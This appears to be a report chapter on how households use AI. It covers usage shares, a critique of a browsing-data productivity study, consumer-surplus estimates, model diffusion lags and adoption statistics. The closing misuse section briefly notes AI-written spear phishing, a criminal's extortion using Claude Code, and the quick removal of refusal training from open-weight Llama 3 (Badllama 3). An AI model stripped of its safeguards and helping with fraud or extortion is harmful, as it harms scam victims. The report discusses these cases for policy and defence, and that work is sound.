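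The non-work share seems to have levelled off since then. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reported that work-related use fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026) put work at around 30% of messages worldwide in February. *OpenAI says Kiwis use ChatGPT to save hours weekly* (Mitchell, 2026) gave a figure for New Zealand in September that implies the same worldwide share. The earlier study's 27% comes from a different sample, so the small rise in work's share may not be real.

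People also do more with ChatGPT the longer they have it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that six months after signing up, users send 50% more messages a day and have tried twice as many kinds of task. But most personal use is still asking questions. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) found that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something, such as a document or an analysis, when they use it for work.

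A larger share of Claude use is for work. In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that personal use of its chat service rose from 35% of conversations in November 2025 to 42% in February 2026, partly because students were on holiday and coursework fell. Anthropic (2026) later found that the personal share was around 35% on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, and conversations about tax were eight times as common on the day before the American tax deadline as on an average day in May. A quarter of personal conversations ended in an explanation, 22% in a recommendation and only 6% in a document.

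Surveys show a similar pattern. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,908 American users in March 2026. About 84% used AI to look for information, 55% for practical guidance and 54% for writing, while just under half used it for their jobs. In the New Zealand survey, which OpenAI published, 51% of the 1,007 respondents had used ChatGPT in the past year to troubleshoot an appliance, 55% to check symptoms before seeing a doctor, and 31% to make a household budget.

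### Browsing before and after ChatGPT

Conversations show what people ask, but not whether the answers save them any time. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, tried to find out from the 2021 to 2024 browsing records of more than 200,000 American households. The households had let the research company Comscore install software on their home computers that recorded every website they visited and how long they stayed.

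Blank and colleagues had a language model sort 160,000 websites into productive, leisure and mixed. The productive category covers paid work, studying, and unpaid useful work at home, such as paying bills or planning a trip, which economists call household production. Google, Amazon and a school's homework site all count as productive, while Facebook is leisure and YouTube is mixed.

Comparing households that took up ChatGPT with those that didn't would be misleading. Someone who loses a job may start using ChatGPT to write cover letters and also spend more time on job sites, which would make it look as if ChatGPT caused the extra job hunting. Economists deal with this by finding an instrument, something that makes people more likely to adopt a product but affects the outcome only through that adoption.

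The instrument here was how the household browsed in 2021, before ChatGPT existed:

1. A language model listed five main activities for each website and judged which ones ChatGPT could do. Wikipedia scored five out of five and Facebook zero.
2. A household's exposure was the share of its 2021 browsing time that it spent on sites scoring four or five.
3. Blank and colleagues compared households of the same income group, age group and city. Those with exposure one standard deviation higher were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024.
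4. They divided the change in browsing that went with exposure by the change in adoption that went with it.

For leisure browsing, the division looks like this:

effect of adopting ChatGPT = 0.029 / 0.019 ≈ 1.5

The result is in logarithms, and it means that leisure browsing rose to about 4.5 times its former level. These are the estimates for the 42,886 households with enough data, comparing 2022 with 2024:

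| | Estimated effect of adopting ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| All browsing time | 3.5 times |
| Leisure browsing time | 4.5 times |
| Productive browsing time | no change |
| Leisure share of browsing | up 31 percentage points |
| Productive share of browsing | down 21 percentage points |

The estimate of 4.5 times is very uncertain. It comes from dividing a small difference in browsing (about 4% more leisure time for one standard deviation more exposure) by a small difference in adoption, which magnifies any error. The 95% confidence interval implied by the published statistics runs from about 1.1 to about 18 times.

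Blank and colleagues think ChatGPT made chores quicker and people spent the time they saved on leisure. Browsing data partly support this. In the half hours when households used ChatGPT, 80% of their browsing was on productive sites, 25 percentage points more than for similar households that never used it. Adopters also spent a smaller share of their time on search engines and a larger share on games.

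But time on productive sites didn't fall, so the extra hours of leisure browsing must have come from something the software didn't track, such as phone use, television or time away from screens. If people moved an hour of video from the phone to the laptop, it would count as an hour of new leisure.

Blank sees a downside to the result. In *AI's big productivity boost?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, he says people don't seem to spend the extra free time learning new skills.

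### How time became a 176% gain

The best-known result of the study is that ChatGPT made people 76% to 176% more efficient at productive tasks online. Nobody observed this, because the records show time spent and not how much people got done. Blank and colleagues inferred it from a model of how people divide their time:

1. They measured what happens when people spend more time online for an unrelated reason. Their instrument this time was rain, which keeps people indoors. When total browsing rose by 1%, leisure browsing rose by 1.37% and productive browsing by 0.93%.
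2. Leisure browsing rose by 1.51 in logarithms after adoption. If people had simply been online more, productive browsing should have risen by 1.51 × 0.93 / 1.37 ≈ 1.02, to about 2.8 times its former level.
3. Productive browsing actually rose by 0.01.
4. They attributed the gap of 1.01 to people finishing their tasks more efficiently. Since e^1.01 is about 2.76, this gives a gain of 176%.

The 76% gain assumes that ChatGPT improved leisure browsing too, by half as much. It also depends on how quickly extra time on an activity loses its value, which can't be estimated from the browsing records. Blank and colleagues set this number at 0.9, the middle of the range they considered plausible. With the same assumption about leisure, the gain would be 29% at 1.0 and less than 2% at the top of their range. The 176% gain assumes no improvement in leisure browsing, so it doesn't depend on this number.

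There is a more serious problem with reading these percentages as gains in speed. The paper's table labels them "scaled", because the method doesn't give the efficiency gain δ directly. It gives

(1 + δ)^(1 − η)

where η measures how time on productive tasks responds to efficiency, and is about 0.84 at the authors' chosen settings. Solving for δ shows what the model actually requires. At the 76% end, households would have to do their productive browsing about 32 times as efficiently as before. At the 176% end, it would be more than 500 times.

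These numbers are far too large to believe. In Blank and colleagues' own example of a dramatic saving, someone with a leaking tap gets repair instructions from ChatGPT in under two minutes instead of browsing for 20 to 30. That is 10 to 15 times faster in an ideal case, yet the model implies at least twice that speedup on average. Probably the leisure estimate is too high, or the model doesn't describe how people browse. The comparison with workplace experiments, where AI sped up tasks by roughly 25% to 56%, doesn't work either, because those experiments measured actual speed rather than inferring it from a model.

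### What the records leave out

The study covers only home computers, so households whose members used ChatGPT only on phones or at work appear as non-users. The data end in 2024, before most of the models in this report existed.

The records can't show whether the results were good. About half of the 30 websites most strongly associated with ChatGPT sessions are for schools or courses, such as Quizlet and Blackboard. A student who has ChatGPT write an essay finishes sooner, which looks like higher efficiency in these records even if the student learned nothing.

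Schooling may also weaken the instrument. Many children were still studying online in 2021, so households that used homework sites heavily that year probably had children. By 2024 those children were three years older and might have spent more time on games even without ChatGPT. Blank and colleagues report that more exposed and less exposed households had similar trends in the year before ChatGPT came out, and that the difference grew mostly in 2024, when adoption rose quickly. This makes it less likely that children getting older explains the difference, but doesn't rule it out.

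### Age and income

The evidence on who adopted ChatGPT is more solid, because the researchers could observe it directly. These are the shares of households that had ever used it on a home computer:

| Group | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All households | 9.3% | 16.3% |
| Youngest (head of household 34 or under) | 14.1% | 24.1% |
| Oldest | 6.3% | 10.6% |
| High income | 12.0% | 20.3% |
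| Low income | 7.1% | 13.3% |

Blank and colleagues describe a widening divide in ChatGPT use. In percentage points, the gap between the youngest and oldest groups did grow, from 7.8 to 13.5, as did the gap between high and low incomes, from 4.9 to 7.0. In relative terms, the age gap barely changed and the income gap narrowed. The youngest households were 2.2 times as likely as the oldest to have used ChatGPT at the end of 2023 and 2.3 times as likely a year later, while the ratio for income fell from 1.7 to 1.5. This pattern is normal for a new product spreading at a similar rate in every group.

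If poorer households rely more on phones to go online, the computer records would exaggerate the income gap. The age gap has probably narrowed since 2024. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that, among users who had given their age, people over 35 were sending a larger share of ChatGPT messages than a year earlier in almost every country.

### How much money would you want to go without?

Consumer surplus is the difference between what something is worth to a person and what they pay for it. If you would pay up to $15 a month for a plan that costs $5, your surplus is $10. When a chatbot is free, the surplus is its entire value, and almost none of it appears in gross domestic product (GDP), which measures what people spend.

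For things people already have, economists often measure surplus by asking how much money they would accept to give them up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues showed each respondent one amount between $1 and $500, chosen at random, and asked whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return. They then fitted a curve to the answers:

share who accept p dollars = Λ(α + β ln p)

Λ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The median value is the amount that half of the users would accept. The mean is the area, up to $500, under the curve that shows the share of users who refuse each amount. Multiplying the mean by the number of users and by 12 gives a yearly total for the country.

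| Survey | Mean per user per month | Median | American users | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | $98 | | 82 million | $97 billion |
| July 2025 | $98 | about $3 | 99 million | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | $124.50 | about $11 | 115 million | $172 billion |
| July 2026 | slightly below March | | above March | $183 billion |

The 2024 total of $97 billion comes from a Wall Street Journal article by Collis and Brynjolfsson. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes the article's comparison of that total with the roughly $7 billion that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned from generative AI in the United States that year. An economics blog post, *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025), calculated that the total is about 0.33% of American GDP, and called this somewhat less than expected. The July 2026 figure is from Stanford Digital Economy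 Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which attributes the latest growth to an increase in users, because the value per user fell slightly.

### Is the estimate several times too high?

*What AI is actually worth*, a blog post by stevenc81, argues that the $172 billion is five to ten times too high and that the real figure is about $25 billion. Nearly all of the reduction comes from correcting for the fact that people usually want more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. A 2002 review by Horowitz and McConnell found that they want about seven times as much on average, and $172 billion divided by seven is about $25 billion.

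But the ratio of seven is an average over many kinds of goods, including public ones such as a cleaner environment. Horowitz and McConnell found smaller ratios for things more like ordinary purchases. A ratio of three would leave about $57 billion. Whether to divide at all is also debatable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the amount people would accept is the right measure for something they already have. The amount they would pay is more useful for estimating what a company could charge.

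The blogger also points out that only about 5.6% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay for it, although the cheapest plan mentioned costs $20 a month and the average user supposedly values AI at $124.50. But people who don't pay still have the free version, so they are only turning down higher limits and better models, which may be worth very little to someone who asks a few questions a day. The 5.6% is a worldwide figure, while a quarter of the Americans in the survey had a paid subscription, including those whose employers paid.

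The blogger also halves the estimate because people could use Google or Wikipedia instead, but the survey question already accounts for that. It asked respondents to give up only AI tools, so anyone happy with a search engine would have accepted a small payment.

The blogger also prefers the median, which would give a total of $16 billion. The median describes a typical user well, but multiplying it by the number of users gives the wrong total. If nine people value something at $1 and one values it at $100, it is worth $109 to them together, but multiplying the median by ten gives $10.

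Still, the mean is far above the median, so much of the total depends on a minority. Slides by the economist Avinash Collis give the answers behind the 2024 figure. When offered $1, 56% preferred to keep their AI tools. The share was 42% at $20, 28% at $150, and 12% at $400. Joining these points with straight lines and measuring the area underneath gives about $98, the published mean. About half of that area lies between $150 and $400.

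The estimate is therefore only as reliable as the answers of people who said they would refuse several hundred dollars. In March 2026, about 270 people saw each amount, and 12% of those offered $500, about 33 people, turned it down. The offers were hypothetical, and people may refuse them more readily than they would real ones. On the other hand, the calculation caps the value of AI to each person at $500 a month, which lowers the total.

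The blogger is right that some of the value comes from work. Using AI for a job added about $9 a month to the median valuation, and some of that benefit goes to employers. Nobody can work out the home share of the $172 billion from the published figures.

The survey's method gives $172 billion for what Americans would want in return for giving AI up. Dividing that by a ratio between three and seven gives $25 billion to $57 billion for what they would pay for it. Even the low end is more than the roughly $12 billion that the blogger estimates consumers spent on AI subscriptions in 2025. The blogger reaches the opposite conclusion by comparing consumers' gains with all AI revenue, most of which came from businesses.

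People's estimates of the time they save don't fit these valuations well. In the New Zealand survey, 45% of respondents said ChatGPT saved them at least four hours a week. At $20 an hour, four hours a week is worth about $350 a month, almost three times the mean American valuation and 30 times the median. Some of that time is saved at work, and people probably also overestimate how much they save.

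AI is still worth much more to a typical user than a cheap model costs to run. The median user wanted about $11 to give up AI for a month. That is about 35 times the cost of a hundred long questions on GPT-6 Luna, but less than twice their cost on the stronger GPT-6.2 Sol.

### Almost no data on home-made tools

All of this evidence is about chatbot use. There is much less on personal tools and on jobs that run by themselves, such as captioning a photo library overnight. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), the company's public figures on ChatGPT use, leave out its coding agent Codex. Blank and colleagues could see visits to ChatGPT's website but not scripts that used the API. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that respondents may forget AI built into other products, so someone who relies on the search in a photo app might not count it as an AI tool.

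Anthropic's reports come closest to answering this question because they sort coding sessions and API traffic, as well as chats, into work and personal use. The personal share is lower in coding sessions and API traffic than in chats, though it rises at weekends. Weekend sessions on Claude Code shift towards designing AI agents, automated trading and games, which suggests that people use the time for hobby projects. But a coding session shows only that somebody was making a tool, and they may have abandoned it soon after.

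The other evidence is mostly makers' own accounts, such as the one about the school-trip database, and these tend to describe successes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' method would work here too. A survey could ask people who have built a tool for themselves how much they would need to be paid to give it up for a month.

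## How soon do capable models reach ordinary people?

The Americans who put a value on AI in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' surveys already used it, but most people in the world don't use it. Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of working-age people used a generative AI product in the second quarter of 2026, according to Nam (2026), in *[Graphic News] S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption*.

After a new frontier model comes out, developers take time to match it with a cheap model, and longer to fit that ability onto a home computer or phone. Both steps mostly take months. People then have to find a use for it and get into the habit of using it, and that habit is taking years to form.

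### From frontier model to cheap model

The release of an open-weight model that matches a closed one is a useful sign that a capability is getting cheap, because rival hosts can then compete to sell it. Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the delay at three months.

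It takes others four months to catch up with a given level, and by then the best models have improved. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. By then, Claude Fable 5 had reached 60.

The real delay is probably longer than these figures suggest. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) notes that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models, which the figures then leave out. Scores also tend to overstate the abilities of open-weight models. Even so, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that people pay Anthropic for. By contrast, it says nobody did valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the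 open-weight model that drew wide attention in January 2025.

The best open-weight models are still large, and very cheap small models take about a year to match the leading ones. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.4 Nano, OpenAI's smallest model of March 2026, scores 146, and o3, OpenAI's strongest model eleven months earlier, scores 147. The margins of error are several points wide, but OpenAI's own comparison suggests a similar delay. In July it said that GPT-5.6 Luna could match the leading models of a year before.

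### From cheap model to home computer

Memory determines which models can run at home. A model with 32 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 16 GB. That fits on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming graphics card with 32 GB. Many phones have 8 to 12 GB, which the model has to share with everything else, so they can run only models with a few billion parameters.

Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on one such card, which it priced at under $2,500, were 6 to 12 months behind the best models of any size. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3, with about 30 billion parameters, scored 53 on an index of general ability in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 when it came out less than eight months earlier. Epoch warns that the delay in real use may be longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular tests.

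That comparison ends in August 2025, and newer forecasts predict a longer delay. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) expects an RTX 5090 to run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 was already more than three months behind the closed models, which would make the total delay about 21 months. *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029* makes a similar forecast for models in the same class as Anthropic's strongest, on home machines costing $1,000 to $5,000. It adds 6 to 12 months before such models do as well in practice as on benchmarks. Both forecasts extend recent trends, which could speed up or stall.

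Many tasks don't need a model close to the frontier. The blogger who wanted to find the people in a decade of old photos used Gemma 4 e2b, a small open-weight model from Google, on an ordinary Windows PC with a gaming graphics card. Claude Code wrote the script, and the model checked whether each picture showed any people. *I Made AI Sort a Decade of My Bad Photos* reports that the run took about 14 hours for 8,271 images, or about six seconds each. The model found people in 4,964 of them and failed to process two. It sometimes counted tiny figures in the distance, which the blogger didn't mind.

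The blogger estimates that the electricity cost about $1. At 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would run a computer drawing 420 watts for the 14 hours, which is plausible for a PC working hard. The blogger compares this with $10 to $40 for a cloud service, but general models have become much cheaper than that, and captioning the same photos on GPT-6 Luna would cost 63 cents at the token counts used earlier.

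Running the model at home therefore didn't save money, even though the blogger already owned the computer. Captioning the 70,000-photo library at this speed would take almost five days and use $8.50 of electricity, compared with $5.31 on Luna. A better card would work faster, but somebody who bought one only to caption photos would never get the $2,500 back. The advantages are that the photos never left the house and that nobody can withdraw the model or raise its price.

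Hardware is also getting more expensive because AI data centres are buying up memory chips. The research firm IDC expected the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% this year, Android Authority reported on 3 December 2026. The shortage affects people who run models at home, because memory determines how good those models can be, and people who use only free chatbots, because they need a phone too.

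### From availability to use

Microsoft counts people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product at least once in the period. It estimates the number from anonymous data on its own products, corrected for each country's mix of devices and its internet access. These are the shares in Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) and Nam's article, with the latest American figure from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026):

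| | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Global North | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| World | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

IT之家 gives 70.1% for the Emirates in the second quarter too, which looks like the previous quarter's figure.

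The country rankings are less reliable than the decimal places suggest. *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026), from the EU's statistics office, Eurostat, reports that 48% of Danes and 20% of Italians aged 16 to 74 said they had used generative AI in the three months before the 2025 survey. Microsoft's estimates for later that year were 28.7% for Denmark and 27.8% for Italy. Eurostat's survey came earlier and included people in their late sixties and seventies, so its number for Denmark should have been the lower one. Microsoft probably undercounts Danes, perhaps because of the devices they use. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) adds that some countries are given a regional average, and that coverage is poor in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

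Across the EU, 33% of people had used generative AI. Use varied most by age, at 64% among people aged 16 to 24 and 7% among those aged 65 to 74. It was 49% among people with a high level of education and 22% among those with little formal education.

Microsoft says the divide in AI use between the Global North and South is widening, from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 a year later. But at both dates, people in the North were about 1.8 times as likely to use AI as people in the South.

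Much of that gap comes from unequal internet access. About 90% of people in the North are online, compared with 66% in the South. Dividing Microsoft's first-quarter shares by these figures gives roughly 31% of internet users in the North and 23% in the South, a ratio of 1.3. Cheaper tokens don't help the third of people in the South who aren't online. Microsoft also names unreliable electricity and a lack of digital skills as obstacles.

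Use of Claude is more unequal. Anthropic's usage index divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. In 2025, the index was 4.6 for Singapore, 2.9 for Canada, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. Anthropic found that countries with 1% higher income per person had about 0.7% more use, so a country twice as rich would have about 1.6 times as much. Since more of Claude's use is for work, these figures are a weaker guide to household use than Microsoft's. In January 2026, Anthropic found little sign that use was evening out across countries, though it was on course to even out across American states within two to five years.

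None of these figures measures how often people use AI. Someone who asked ChatGPT one question in May counts the same as someone who uses it every hour. People can also use a product regularly and miss its best features. In August 2025, Sam Altman said that the share of free ChatGPT users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% within days of GPT-5's launch, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Subscribers had been paying for access to reasoning models for most of a year, but most of them weren't choosing one from the menu before GPT-5 made the choice automatic.

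### Why people don't use AI

Eurostat asked non-users for their main reason. Spain's statistics office, INE, reports every reason people gave, so its column adds up to more than 100%.

| Reason | EU, main reason | Spain, all reasons |
|---|---|---|
| No need | 64% | 67.1% |
| Didn't know how to use it | 14% | 43.4% |
| Didn't know it existed | 9% | 24.7% |
| Privacy or security | 7% | 43.8% |
| Other | about 6% | 27.8% |

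Neither column lists cost as a separate answer. Someone whose main reason was cost could only have chosen "other", so cost was the main reason for at most about 6% of non-users in the EU. That makes sense when basic chatbots are free. The survey didn't ask users why they don't use AI more, and some may well find the paid plans too expensive.

"No need" was the top reason non-users gave in every eurozone country, according to ING's *AI monthly*. That answer can mean several things. A retired person who enjoys writing letters may have no use for a drafting tool, while someone else may spend an hour a month on forms without knowing that a chatbot could explain them. ING suggests that non-users may have to see practical applications before they adopt AI, and some of those applications don't fully exist yet. By the break-even rule, these people put the value of a result close to zero, and no cut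 in running cost can make up for that.

### Will near-zero prices be enough?

One view is that falling prices will spread capable models through daily life within a few years. Altman wrote in February 2025 that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year and that lower prices lead to much more use. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) makes a more cautious claim about price, that any ability AI has today will soon be very cheap if the trends continue.

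This view explains why capable models soon become cheap or able to run at home, and why the number of tokens processed through OpenRouter has grown hugely. It also explains how AI reaches people who never decided to use it. Google said in July 2025 that the AI summaries in its search results had two billion users a month. A company can put a model's answer above the results of billions of free searches only if each answer costs very little. Microsoft's measure leaves out AI built into other software, so it misses some of this use.

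In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the pace will be slower. They separate progress in AI methods from the building of useful products, and both from adoption by people and organisations. Adoption, they argue, moves only as fast as people change their habits, rules and ways of working. Their main historical example is electricity in factories, where the benefits took nearly forty years to arrive because owners had to redesign the whole building and retrain workers. They also cite a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

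Their view explains the differences between countries better. A token costs the same in Dubai and Chicago, and ChatGPT is free in both, but people in the Emirates are more than twice as likely to use AI. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* notes that American leadership in building AI hasn't by itself led to broad use. Middle East AI News' *UAE extends global lead in AI adoption* attributes the country's lead to early government programmes and training, and reports that about 67% of people there trust AI, compared with 32% in the United States. The link between trust and use is only a correlation, and using AI may itself build trust.

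Attention is scarce even at an AI company, where employees know the tools well and have little reason to worry about the price. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Reading everything the agents produced would take non-technical staff half their working week. Employees' output did rise as they adopted new tools, which supports the view that capable models reach people sooner.

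South Korea's share of users rose by 15 percentage points in a year, which suggests that habits can change quickly. Microsoft links the growth to GPT-5, which was much better in Korean, and sees a similar effect in Japan. On one test of general knowledge, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about 50% of questions correctly in Japanese and GPT-4o about 80%. If Microsoft is right, better quality in people's own language contributed more to the growth than lower prices did, because ChatGPT was already free.

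The pace of adoption so far doesn't settle the argument. Microsoft's estimate of worldwide adoption rose from 15.1% in the first half of 2025 to 18.8% a year later. It will pass 50% in late 2034 if it keeps gaining 3.7 points a year, or around the end of 2030 if it keeps growing by a quarter each year. Growth will probably slow once most people who are online and interested have started using AI, unless internet access improves.

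Prices may also start to fall more slowly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to serve them.

The two sides have since moved closer. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk* with the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses people within a few years. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until it can do nearly everything that people can, and that it would stop being normal if that happened soon. An AI that could notice by itself what a household needs would remove most of the reasons people now give for not using one. The two sides now disagree mainly about when such a system will exist.

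The example of factory electricity fits households less well than companies, because a person can start using AI at home without rebuilding anything or getting a committee's approval. But households also have no manager to tell them to use AI and no training budget. Cheap models will probably spread quickly where they come built into phones, search pages or email programs, and slowly where people have to work out for themselves what to ask for.

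### Cheap misuse

Like photo captions, mass fraud and junk content consist of many items, each worth little. A scammer loses almost nothing when a message is clumsy, so nobody has to read messages before they go out.

Suppose a scam earns $1,000 from each victim. If a worker earning $2 an hour spends five minutes tailoring each message, a message costs 17 cents, and the scam breaks even with one victim per 6,000 messages. A small model can read 1,000 tokens about the target and write a 200-token message for a fiftieth of a cent, which lowers the break-even point to one victim per five million messages. Cheap tokens help scammers less with delivering the messages, collecting the money and avoiding arrest.

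In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent emails to 101 volunteers, in groups of about 25. Of those who got ordinary spam, 12% clicked a link, compared with 54% of those who got emails an AI had researched and written by itself. Emails by human experts also got 54%. Reuters and Heiding then tested chatbot-written emails on 108 older Americans in 2025, and about 11% clicked. The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 counted about $893 million of losses in complaints that involved AI, out of nearly $21 billion in total. Victims often can't tell how a scammer wrote a message, so the AI share could be much higher.

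Junk writing has grown too. The marketing firm Graphite analysed 65,000 English-language web articles and estimated in October 2025 that AI had written about half of the new ones. The share levelled off during 2024 even though prices kept falling, so cost probably no longer limited it by then. Graphite also found that people wrote 86% of the articles ranking in Google's results, which suggests most of the junk gets few readers.

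The burden often falls on whoever has to read the material. The project behind curl, a free program that moves data between computers, used to pay for reports of security holes. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the payments in January 2026 after a flood of plausible but wrong reports. Previously, writing a convincing report took enough skill and time to keep most bad ones out.

Job applications relied on a similar filter. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert studied cover letters on a site for freelancers. Before AI, employers treated a letter tailored to the job as a sign of a capable applicant. Once anyone could produce one, the sign lost its value. They estimate that without it, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. People writing their own letters at home still benefit from an AI draft, but the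 benefit shrinks as more people use one.

Other safeguards depend on a company controlling access to its model. The company can refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. In August 2025 Anthropic said it had banned a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. These measures don't work on models that people have downloaded and run themselves. Open-weight models can be trained to refuse harmful requests, but that training can be removed quickly. In *Badllama 3* (2024), Volkov removed it from the smaller Llama 3 model in one minute and from the larger one in 30 minutes, using a single graphics chip.

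Epoch's conclusion for regulators is that whatever frontier models can do will probably be widely available without restrictions in less than a year. If so, a rule that binds only the few leading companies would work only temporarily, for a period that depends on the delays described above.

Defenders can still use that time. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an early version of its Mythos model, which is very good at finding security holes, only to selected organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix the holes first. Defenders can use the cheap models too. In Heiding and colleagues' study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97% of the phishing emails with no false alarms. Having a small model check 20 emails a day costs less than a dollar a year. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that protection belongs on the receiving end anyway, because a model writing a persuasive email has no information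 about whether it is for marketing or fraud, while a mail filter can check where the message came from.

The reply is strong for email, where a few providers can protect billions of people without those people doing anything. It is weaker for phone calls, text messages and small websites, where people have to find and install the protection themselves, and many of those most at risk are in the age group where only 7% had used generative AI. If cheap AI writing also lets scammers send ten times as many messages, a filter that misses 3% of them would have to miss only 0.3% to keep the number reaching people's inboxes the same.
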